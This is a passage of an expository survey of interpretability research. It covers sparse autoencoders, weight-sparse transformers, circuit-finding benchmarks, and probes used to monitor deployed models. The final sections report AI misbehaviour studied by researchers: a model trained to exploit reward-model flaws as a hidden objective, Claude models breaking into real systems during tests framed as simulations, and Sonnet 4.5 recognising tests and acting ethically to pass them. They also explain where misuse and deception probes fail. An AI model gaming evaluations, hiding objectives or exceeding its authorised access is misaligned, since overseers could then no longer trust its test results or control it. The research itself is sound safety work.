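Features also split as a dictionary grows. The smallest Sonnet dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same splitting in the one-layer transformer, and conjectured that a small dictionary summarises groups of similar "true features" that a larger one would separate. They had not expected such dense groups from their toy model. If the conjecture is right, a small dictionary is still useful, but the number of features a researcher finds depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the model.

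Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. They estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Failing to find a feature for a rare and dangerous concept is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

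Some representations need at least two dimensions rather than a single direction, including the circles and helices that language models use for numbers. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year, partly by grouping related autoencoder features. A researcher who looked at those features one by one could easily miss the circles.

The reconstructions also contain errors, and those for Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Some of this error comes from missing concepts, because larger dictionaries find concepts in what smaller ones left over.

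### The same scores on random networks

An autoencoder might find readable features because of patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer and trained another autoencoder on it. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file", and most of the others made little sense. The team concluded that training had given the original model richer structure.

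*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used a common automatic test in which a language model describes a feature after reading examples of text on which the feature is active, and then a language model uses the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activate the feature. In many settings, features from randomised models scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was clear in the smallest model but narrowed as the models grew, so the reassuring result from a one-layer transformer did not hold for the larger models.

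A feature that responds only to the word "file" is easy to describe, which helps to explain the high scores. Heap and colleagues could tell trained models from randomised ones by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those in randomised models did not. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that high average scores are not evidence that autoencoders find anything of value in trained models, not that they find nothing. The interventions on Sonnet are better evidence, because they changed the model's answers in ways that could be predicted from the descriptions.

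### DeepMind's tests on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, which can use any pattern in the activations. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes, which also needed little compute. The team then made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

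Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar result across many datasets. They chose difficult conditions in which readable features might be expected to help, but logistic regression did better on average in each one. Simpler methods also found much the same misleading correlations and faulty data as autoencoders, which had seemed good at exposing them. In another study, however, autoencoder features made better detectors of personal information, although they did worse on English text alone.

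When DeepMind's team later explained its change of direction, it regretted judging progress by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. New designs reduced the reconstruction error, but nobody knew what that meant in practice. The team felt that in the first six months after the one-layer results, it had learned little about whether autoencoders could make any activation interpretable. It learned far more from tasks with a measurable outcome.

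The team still considers autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for. For example, autoencoders helped reveal that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing. When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, the team recommends collecting examples of it and training a probe on them.

### Interference weights

Finding the right features would not be enough to explain a model, because researchers also need to know how the features affect one another. In the two-feature network, the effective connections between inputs and outputs are

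WᵀW = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

The 1s carry each feature to its own output. The −1s connect unrelated features and exist only because those features share a dimension. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. A researcher who read a circuit from the full table of connections would find many that serve no purpose.

When pairs of toy networks were trained from different random starts, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In 2023, the connections from features to output tokens in Anthropic's two one-layer transformers had shown a similar pattern, which suggests that interference weights also occur in real language models.

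In the simplest toy network, a researcher could remove most of the interference by ignoring small weights. This method fails in a more realistic version, where useful and useless connections overlap in size. Researchers could tell them apart by disabling each connection and checking whether the loss rises, but the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features. A dictionary of 10 million features has 100 trillion possible pairs, and Anthropic's researchers worry that they will eventually need billions of features. They designed attribution graphs largely to avoid this problem, which is one reason those graphs explain single prompts rather than a whole model.

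Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when studying a model's alignment, but they are not fully convinced and call their note very preliminary. The weights still affect what a model computes, and an attacker might exploit them. In the 2022 toy model, vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input more than tripled as superposition formed.

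### Sparse autoencoders in late 2026

Tests on toy data with known features have also exposed a weakness in the autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Heap and colleagues had found nearly perfect recovery on simpler artificial data when the sparsity penalty was well chosen and the dictionary was large enough. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that a dictionary is correct, and success on one toy problem is only weak evidence that a dictionary for a language model is correct.

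As of late 2026, the best-supported use of sparse autoencoders is to find candidate features that researchers can then test by intervening on the model. The evidence is much weaker for treating an autoencoder's dictionary of features as a complete list of a model's concepts, or for preferring it to an ordinary probe when the concept is already known. The DeepMind team thinks related tools, such as the transcoders used in Anthropic's attribution graphs, probably share many of these strengths and weaknesses.

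## Experiments that link small and large networks

A sparse autoencoder separates a model's features after training. OpenAI's interpretability team has tried to keep features separate during training, by training language models in which nearly every weight is zero. Because these models are small and need a lot of compute, the team also looked for a way to connect them to ordinary ones. Other researchers have tested their tools on networks whose mechanism is already known, or copied a network that had already been explained into a larger one. These experiments all try to build or test the link between networks rather than assume it.

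### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every neuron connects to every entry in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) wanted each neuron to connect to only a few, so that the model would be less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each update, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept usually shrank over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

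The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find the circuit for a task, they gave an on/off switch to every node, meaning every neuron, every channel of an attention head, and every point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. In a second round of training, they kept the weights fixed and searched for the fewest nodes that could still do the task. They froze every other node at its average activation over the training data (mean ablation). The circuit usually had to reach a loss of 0.15, roughly what a model gets by always giving the right token a probability of 86%.

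The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues disabled only a task's circuit, performance on that task collapsed.

### A circuit with nine connections

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works as follows:

1. Near the input, one MLP neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
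2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the end of the string attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
3. The same head copies the second neuron's signal to the output, which raises the score of the matching mark.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. A person could check all of them, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have understood this circuit without data from the task.

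Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. A short flat list might have one open bracket in 20 tokens, an average of 0.05, and a short nested list two in 20, or 0.1. But a nested list of 60 tokens with two open brackets has an average of only 0.033, lower than that of the short flat list. The researchers predicted that long nested lists would lead the model to use one closing bracket instead of two, and they did. Long nested lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability.

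That last result is a small case of transfer, since an explanation of a sparse model predicted a mistake in dense ones. It does not establish that the dense models also average brackets, because models that track nesting differently may also do worse on long lists.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered zeros inefficiently. At a fixed model size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider improves this trade-off. Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand for only three tasks, which they chose because the tasks looked simple, and each took about a day. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models remain unexplained. The researchers had trouble keeping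 models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and the November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this difficulty and the extra computation as problems.

### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to reach the abilities of the most advanced dense ones, so they also looked for a way to use them to explain dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and added a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder f, which converts the dense model's activations d into the sparse model's activations s, and a decoder g, which converts them back. Training pushes the two models towards

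fᵢ(dᵢ) ≈ sᵢ and gᵢ(sᵢ) ≈ dᵢ

at every bridge i. It also uses hybrid runs, in which one model processes the first few layers, a bridge converts the result, and the other model finishes. The hybrid's predictions have to match those of the dense model.

A researcher can then change one understandable channel in the sparse model and carry the change across. If the channel has the value s on the current prompt and s′ on a contrasting one, the change to the dense model is

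Δd = α · (s′ − s) · r

where r is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel and α sets the strength, from 0 to 1.

Gao and colleagues reported two such experiments, both on the same four-layer dense model. In the first, the prompt contained a double-quoted string, and they set the channel for quotation mark type to its single-quote value. The dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines such as "while True", which need a colon, from lines such as "return True", which don't. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

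These experiments show that a channel in the sparse model can identify a direction that affects the dense model's answer. They don't show whether the dense model computes the type of quotation mark in the same steps. A bridge could translate the result of a computation correctly even if the two models reached it differently, just as the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms compute the same sum by different methods. The training also forces the models to correspond, so their agreement is not evidence that separately trained models would agree.

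The team hopes to train bridged sparse models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. This would take much less compute than covering everything a large model does. As of early December 2026, no larger test of the bridges appears to be public.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) is the most direct follow-up, and it tests the pruning rather than the bridges. Drori trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods" should continue with "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, apparently by assembling a circuit for something the model does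 not do. The sensible version of the task, which continues with "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes.

Another task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name. On those sentences, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the gender opposite to that of the second. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it must have mostly used the first rule, but many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that used only the second.

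Drori disabled nodes by setting them to zero, and acknowledges that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although they would have had around 100 nodes even for choosing a pronoun. The results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. More encouragingly for sparse training, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

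It is less clear whether sparse and dense models use the same circuits. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained a pretrained GPT-2 further to make its attention sparser. The new circuits overlapped with the old ones by about 40–50%, so the extra training reorganised the computation rather than just removing unimportant connections.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, used transformers with about 416 million parameters that predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared groups of connections in a dense model and a sparse one, in which 75% of the weights are zero, and found that the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance. The two models seemed to share many more attention heads, but this was partly because a fixed rule chose among heads with tied scores. When Sheng and Fu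 broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. Low overlap does not prove that the mechanisms differ, but it means that a sparse model's circuit does not show where to look in a dense one.

### Testing tools on networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can't calculate how often a tool finds the wrong circuit in an ordinary model, because they don't know the right one. They can avoid this problem by choosing the mechanism in advance. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. One example program computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. The compiled network has an MLP layer that marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head that averages the marks so far. For "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

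Compiled networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own dimensions, which rules out superposition. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more realistic networks to follow the same programs. During training, they swapped a component's activation on one input for its activation on another. The output had to change as the program predicted if the component belonged to the intended circuit, and stay the same otherwise. The collection has 86 networks, most of them based on compiled programs.

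Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare five tools. One of them, ACDC, works backwards through a network and removes each connection that has little effect on the output. Attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen attribution patching score about 91% of the time, but an improved version of attribution patching did about as well as ACDC. ACDC also scored higher about 74% of the time against a tool that learns an on/off mask for each component, much as Gao and colleagues' pruning does. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits people had found by hand, had shown no clear difference between ACDC and the mask tool.

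Researchers can also use the known circuits to check the tests themselves. Gupta and colleagues applied mean ablation to everything outside the correct circuit, which ideally would not affect performance. In 14 networks that choose among categories, accuracy afterwards ranged from 63% to 100%. In two that output a number, it was 0% and 53%, with any change of 0.05 or more counted as an error. These results show that a correct circuit can fail an ablation test, which adds to Drori's finding that a wrong circuit can pass one. The failures may occur because ablating so many components at once pushes the rest of the network into states it never normally enters.

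A newer test bed lets researchers check feature-finding tools on a model of ordinary language. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time, which encourages each neuron to specialise. In an automatic test of how well a short description predicts when a neuron is active, the model's neurons scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing.

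They then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one MLP layer. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the layer's output from the output itself, while the transcoder learns to predict it from the layer's input. They gave both the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time, neither of which is known for an ordinary model.

| Tool | Error in rebuilding the layer's output | Average cosine similarity to the true directions | Equivalent angle |
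|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 3.8% | 0.465 | 62° |
| Transcoder | 1.0% | 0.709 | 45° |

A perfect match would have a similarity of 1 and an angle of 0°. Even the transcoder, which rebuilt the output almost exactly, was far from a perfect match on the typical direction. Its advantage over the autoencoder may not extend to circuits with several steps, since a related tool merged such steps into one in the toy model from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

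Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to study how a dense network packs features together. They trained a dense MLP layer to imitate the sparse one and found that each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. Researchers know both the dense layer and the separate features it combines, which is never the case with a commercial model.

### Does accuracy on known networks predict accuracy on large models?

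Some evidence suggests that the more natural networks in *InterpBench* are better stand-ins for ordinary trained networks than compiled ones are. Gupta and colleagues removed the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and measured each network's remaining accuracy. They did the same with ordinary networks trained on the same tasks. The results for the *InterpBench* and ordinary networks had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.57 for compiled and ordinary networks. ACDC also generally found circuits more easily in compiled networks, so a high score on those probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere.

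But all of these networks are tiny, and nobody appears to have measured whether a tool's accuracy on them predicts its accuracy on large trained models. This would be difficult to measure because the correct answers for a large model aren't known. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing such tools, includes a leaderboard for methods that find circuits. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the leaderboard scores each method by how faithful its circuits are across a range of circuit sizes. The most effective methods in the shared task combined several tools or filtered out components whose effects were unstable. But if the wrong circuit can get a high faithfulness score, a tool could do well on this benchmark and still be inaccurate. Researchers could test accuracy more directly by planting a known mechanism in a large model and seeing which tools recover it,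 although a planted mechanism may be easier to find than one the model learned.

Gupta and colleagues argue that their benchmark is most useful for ruling tools out, because a tool that cannot find the right circuit in these small networks will not give faithful results on the most advanced models. This is plausible but too strong as a general rule. Gradients in their networks were unusually small, possibly because the researchers trained them until they followed the programs perfectly, and this may have put gradient-based tools at a disadvantage. Failure on a network whose circuit is known is a good reason to distrust a tool until someone can explain the failure.

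### Copying an explained circuit into a larger network

Researchers can also make two networks share a mechanism by putting one inside the other. In 2024 Philip Quirke and colleagues trained a small transformer to add whole numbers and worked out its algorithm in detail, including the rare cases that such models often get wrong. In 55,555 + 44,445, for example, a carry from the last column runs through all the others, and the model has to account for it before writing the first digit of the answer. The researchers then copied the trained network into a larger, untrained one and trained the combination to do both addition and subtraction.

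The larger network reused much of the addition circuit for both tasks, which made its method of subtraction easier to verify. The experiment avoids the extrapolator's circle because the researchers knew where the circuit came from and where they had put it. They still had to examine the combined network, since further training could have changed the circuit or led the network to bypass it.

The larger network was very small compared with a language model, and its tasks were closely related to the original one. A model with billions of parameters might develop its own way of adding and not use the inserted circuit. The experiment also provides no evidence about models that weren't built around an explained circuit, including those now in public use, so it is more relevant to building new models than to interpreting existing ones.

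### Simplified models that fail on unfamiliar inputs

Most explanations simplify a network, and the simplification may hold only for the inputs that researchers used to make it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this with two-layer transformers that had learned to match 20 types of bracket. They compressed the keys and queries in the second attention layer to a few dimensions, as Lieberum and colleagues had done with Chinchilla, and compared the simplified network's predictions with the original's.

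With just four dimensions, the simplified network agreed with the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers, so a researcher who relied on it would have underestimated what the original could do. By contrast, a second simplification that put all the network's attention on the single highest-scoring bracket did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training.

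They repeated the compression on four-layer models trained to predict the next character in Java code, this time simplifying one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals better on Java than on other programming languages. This gap was larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier than for spaces and common keywords. Predicting those brackets and names requires precise use of a particular piece of the text. In the most extreme case, simplifying what seemed to be an induction head reduced agreement with the original model on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. However, they found no clear gap on Java code that differed from the training examples only in being more deeply nested.

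Friedman and colleagues suggest that compression keeps the features that vary most and discards weaker ones, which may matter only in unfamiliar situations. If so, building the simplification from more varied data would help only partly. More varied data did help in a related experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a circuit found from either of two tasks alone was not faithful to both, but a circuit found from an equal mixture of the two was.

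The bracket and Java experiments used small networks, so they do not show how large the problem is in a large model. But Chinchilla also had this problem: its compressed heads worked on the usual letters A to D but did much worse with random ones. The gaps were largest on algorithmic tasks, the kind that researchers prefer for small networks.

### What a good transfer test would include

None of these experiments combines all the checks needed for a convincing test of transfer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model with 7 billion parameters tracks nested lists by averaging brackets, as the sparse model does. Before looking inside the large model, the researcher should write down a prediction and what result would count as a failure. For example, the prediction could be that the model makes more mistakes as a nested list gets longer, and that an internal signal for nesting falls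 roughly in proportion to the list's length. A large model has thousands of attention heads, so a researcher who looks through them first will probably find one that resembles the expected head.

The prediction has to distinguish averaging from at least one plausible alternative, such as keeping an exact count of unclosed brackets. Longer lists are a good test because they should affect an exact count much less than an average. Gao and colleagues also got their sparse model to make a mistake by putting an unmatched open bracket in a comment before the list. That would be a poor test here because an exact counter would make the same mistake unless it ignored comments.

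Next, the researcher should run the test on several model sizes between the sparse model and the large one, ideally with more than one training run of each, because results can change with size. In Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, the relative importance of two kinds of head changed steadily as models grew. If the averaging signal similarly explains less of the behaviour in larger models, a good result at 400 million parameters is not a reason to expect one at 7 billion.

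The researcher should then intervene on the large model, for example by raising the signal on a long nested list to the level it has on a short one. If the model averages brackets, it should now close the list correctly. Given Friedman and colleagues' results, some of the lists should come from programming languages that weren't used to find the signal. If the researcher also claims to have found the whole circuit, disabling everything else at once is not enough, because the effects of the disabled parts may cancel out. A commenter on Drori's post recommends using an optimiser to find the combination of other parts that does the most damage when disabled. If the circuit still works, its success is much less likely to be due to a lucky cancellation.

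Finally, the researcher should repeat the whole search on a nonsense task like Drori's and on networks of the same design with random weights. The random networks would have exposed the misleading autoencoder scores described earlier. These controls help estimate how often the test finds the mechanism when it is absent. If the search finds an "averaging head" in 6 of 20 random networks, the test is weak, even if its result on the real model is impressive. The false-positive rate could be even higher in trained models, because they contain more structure that a researcher could mistake for the mechanism.

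## Monitoring and auditing large models

Developers can still use an explanation that fails some of these checks if their purpose requires less evidence. A signal that raises an alarm only needs to be more common in bad episodes than in good ones, because a further check follows. Developers diagnosing a behaviour they have already seen need evidence that something inside the model contributed to it, which usually takes an intervention. Developers certifying that a danger is absent need to know how likely their search was to find it, including on inputs nobody has tried.

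A probe that detects requests for help with a cyberattack is useful even if developers cannot explain how the model works, and even if the model itself does not use the information the probe relies on. But a developer who knows only that the probe's output correlates with such requests cannot predict which new inputs will break the correlation.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose one episode in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of bad episodes and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. The table shows the results for a million episodes.

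| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad episodes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good episodes | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right, or about 0.9%. In general, if r is the share of episodes that are bad, d the share of those that the monitor catches and f its rate of false alarms,

P(bad | alarm) = d·r / (d·r + f·(1 − r)).

A developer who blocked every flagged episode would disrupt about 111 good ones for each bad one stopped. If each alarm instead triggers a second check with the same error rates, and the two checks make mistakes independently, about 81 bad episodes and 100 good ones remain flagged, so about 45% of the flagged episodes are bad. A second check that made the same mistakes as the first would flag the same episodes and remove no false alarms.

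Diagnosis has a different starting point because something has already gone wrong. If an investigator gives a suspected internal state even odds of being present, a positive reading from a detector with these error rates raises the probability that the state is present to 98.9%. However, the error rates come from ordinary episodes, and an episode that ended badly is probably unusual in other ways that could also set off the detector. A positive reading also would not show that the state caused the behaviour.

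Certification depends on how likely an episode is to be bad when the monitor raises no alarm. That chance is about 1 in 99,000, much lower than the 1 in 10,000 for all episodes, but ten bad episodes per million still go unnoticed. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one episode in 10,000 is bad, a developer would need about 33,000 test episodes without a confirmed bad one, and would have to investigate about 330 false alarms. For a limit of one in a million, the developer would need 3.3 million episodes. Both test sizes assume that the tests resemble real use and that the monitor catches 90% of the kind of misbehaviour in question.

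Anthropic faced a similar problem when it searched its own records, using text rather than activations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests they had been told were simulations. In its widest search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the four known incidents, or one per 2.3 million flagged transcripts, and nothing else as severe.

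An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the incidents. It had left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which included the fourth incident. A detector's error rate does not account for records left out of the search.

### Probes in deployed models

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes to detect misuse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe gives each token a score,

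z = W·ψ + b,

where ψ contains activations from all of the model's layers, and W and b are what the probe learns. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that reads the text. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

The training labels describe whole exchanges, although the harmful part may come only at the end. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position's loss by the exponential of that average. A position with an average of +4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with −4. Low scores on a harmless opening then add almost nothing to the loss, even if the exchange later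 turns harmful, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

Probes need little extra compute because they use activations the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. On attacks saved from earlier tests, their probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier. The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, which made the probe a better complement for the second check.

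Anthropic ran the full system on real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, without letting it act on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage dismissed about 99% of the probe's alarms. Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. These results are good evidence for the combined system, but the probe would be a poor classifier on its own at the threshold Anthropic chose.

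*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that informed the probes in Google's public Gemini models. The researchers trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on other kinds of input, including some close to a million tokens long.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary inputs flagged |
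|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe that Kramár and colleagues selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe failed because it averages scores across the whole input. If 100 tokens score +10 and 900,000 score −1, the average is still about −1. The selected probe instead averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. Taking the highest result can cause false alarms, since a long input has more windows that might score high by chance. One design that relied on the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack in the test but flagged 82% of ordinary long inputs.

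Sending only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using Flash for every case, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe that carries a memory from token to token. It has about 350,000 parameters and reads the activations of Beam, a Reflection AI model with 501 billion parameters. In long conversations in which a model uses tools, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while another company's language model detected 72.7% by reading the text. Running the probe on an extra processor reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% with 64 users at once.

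Alfano and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set would raise an alarm. If that rate held in real use and one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, about 0.2% of alarms would be for harmful conversations. The false-alarm rate in real use should be lower, because they chose harmless conversations that were hard to tell from harmful ones. However, a language model assigned the labels and left a passage unlabelled when its reasoning reached no clear answer, so the 93.1% figure probably leaves out many of the most ambiguous cases.

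Researchers measured all of these error rates on the model they wanted to monitor, not on a small network. In Gemini, a rate measured on short inputs did not even hold for long inputs to the same model. Kramár and colleagues trace the linear probe itself not to toy models but to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who used it to find out what information the layers of a network contain.

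### Detecting deception in unfamiliar cases

Researchers have plenty of examples of misuse to train monitors on, but far fewer of a capable model deceiving its developers. They therefore train deception probes on simple, artificial cases and hope that the probes work on realistic ones.

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B. Their training data included pairs of instructions to be honest or dishonest. They tested the probes on situations in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses triggered a false alarm, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. They still judged it insufficient as a robust defence. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, fewer than 1% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

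Anthropic had reported a similar success in 2024 with models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. The researchers built a probe from a general question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using examples of the trigger. The probe ranked bad responses above good ones more than 99% of the time. Deliberately training the models to misbehave may have left an unusually clear signal.

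Later tests were less encouraging. *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 collection of more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four open models, includes lies that a reader could not identify from the transcript alone. Existing detectors, including some that read activations, systematically failed to detect certain types of lies. This is a serious limitation because developers most need internal evidence when a lie leaves no sign in the text.

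Probes that distinguish true statements from false ones may have a related problem. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) compares linear and non-linear classifiers with asking the model whether a statement is correct, and concludes that a model's representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance to familiar text. If so, a probe may work well on new facts in a familiar style but fail when only the style changes.

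A 95% detection rate therefore applies only to a particular type of deception. Such a probe can still be worth running as an alarm, because it takes little compute and may catch something that a text monitor misses, but the absence of an alarm is much less informative than an alarm.

### An audit with a planted objective

The clearest test of diagnosis used a model whose fault the organisers already knew. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They gave it invented documents describing such flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to act on some of them. The model also began to exploit flaws that the documents described but the later training had not covered.

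Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model, without knowing what the organisers had done. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, did not. The successful techniques included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to expose the objective.

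The audit shows that outsiders can discover why a model behaves strangely, and that access helps. It is unclear how much the autoencoders contributed, because every team that could use them could also search the training data. The planted documents also described the flaws openly, whereas an objective that arose by accident would probably leave no such description.

The result also does not establish a reliable detection rate. If each well-equipped team had an independent chance of success, three successes in three attempts would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a chance as low as 37%. All three teams also examined the same model, so the result covers only one hidden objective. Estimating a useful rate would require testing many models with different hidden objectives, including some not planted through documents, as well as normal models to measure false alarms.

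This is nonetheless the case to which research on small networks contributed most directly. That research supplied the sparse autoencoder used in the audit, although nobody knows whether the audit would have failed without it.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero

Auditors can also work out why a test result looks too good. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass.

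Anthropic's researchers then steered the model away from a direction in its activations that represented being tested. The DeepMind team reports that misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, which suggests that the model got a perfect score partly because it recognised the test.

The tests use staged situations that are more tempting than ordinary work, so the 8% does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. The DeepMind team also describes the correction as partial, so the model may still have recognized the tests to some degree. Steering can also have unintended effects on a model, which could raise the rate for reasons unrelated to recognizing the test. Comparing the result with equally large changes in random directions helps separate these explanations. The safest conclusion is that the original 0% was not good evidence of safety.

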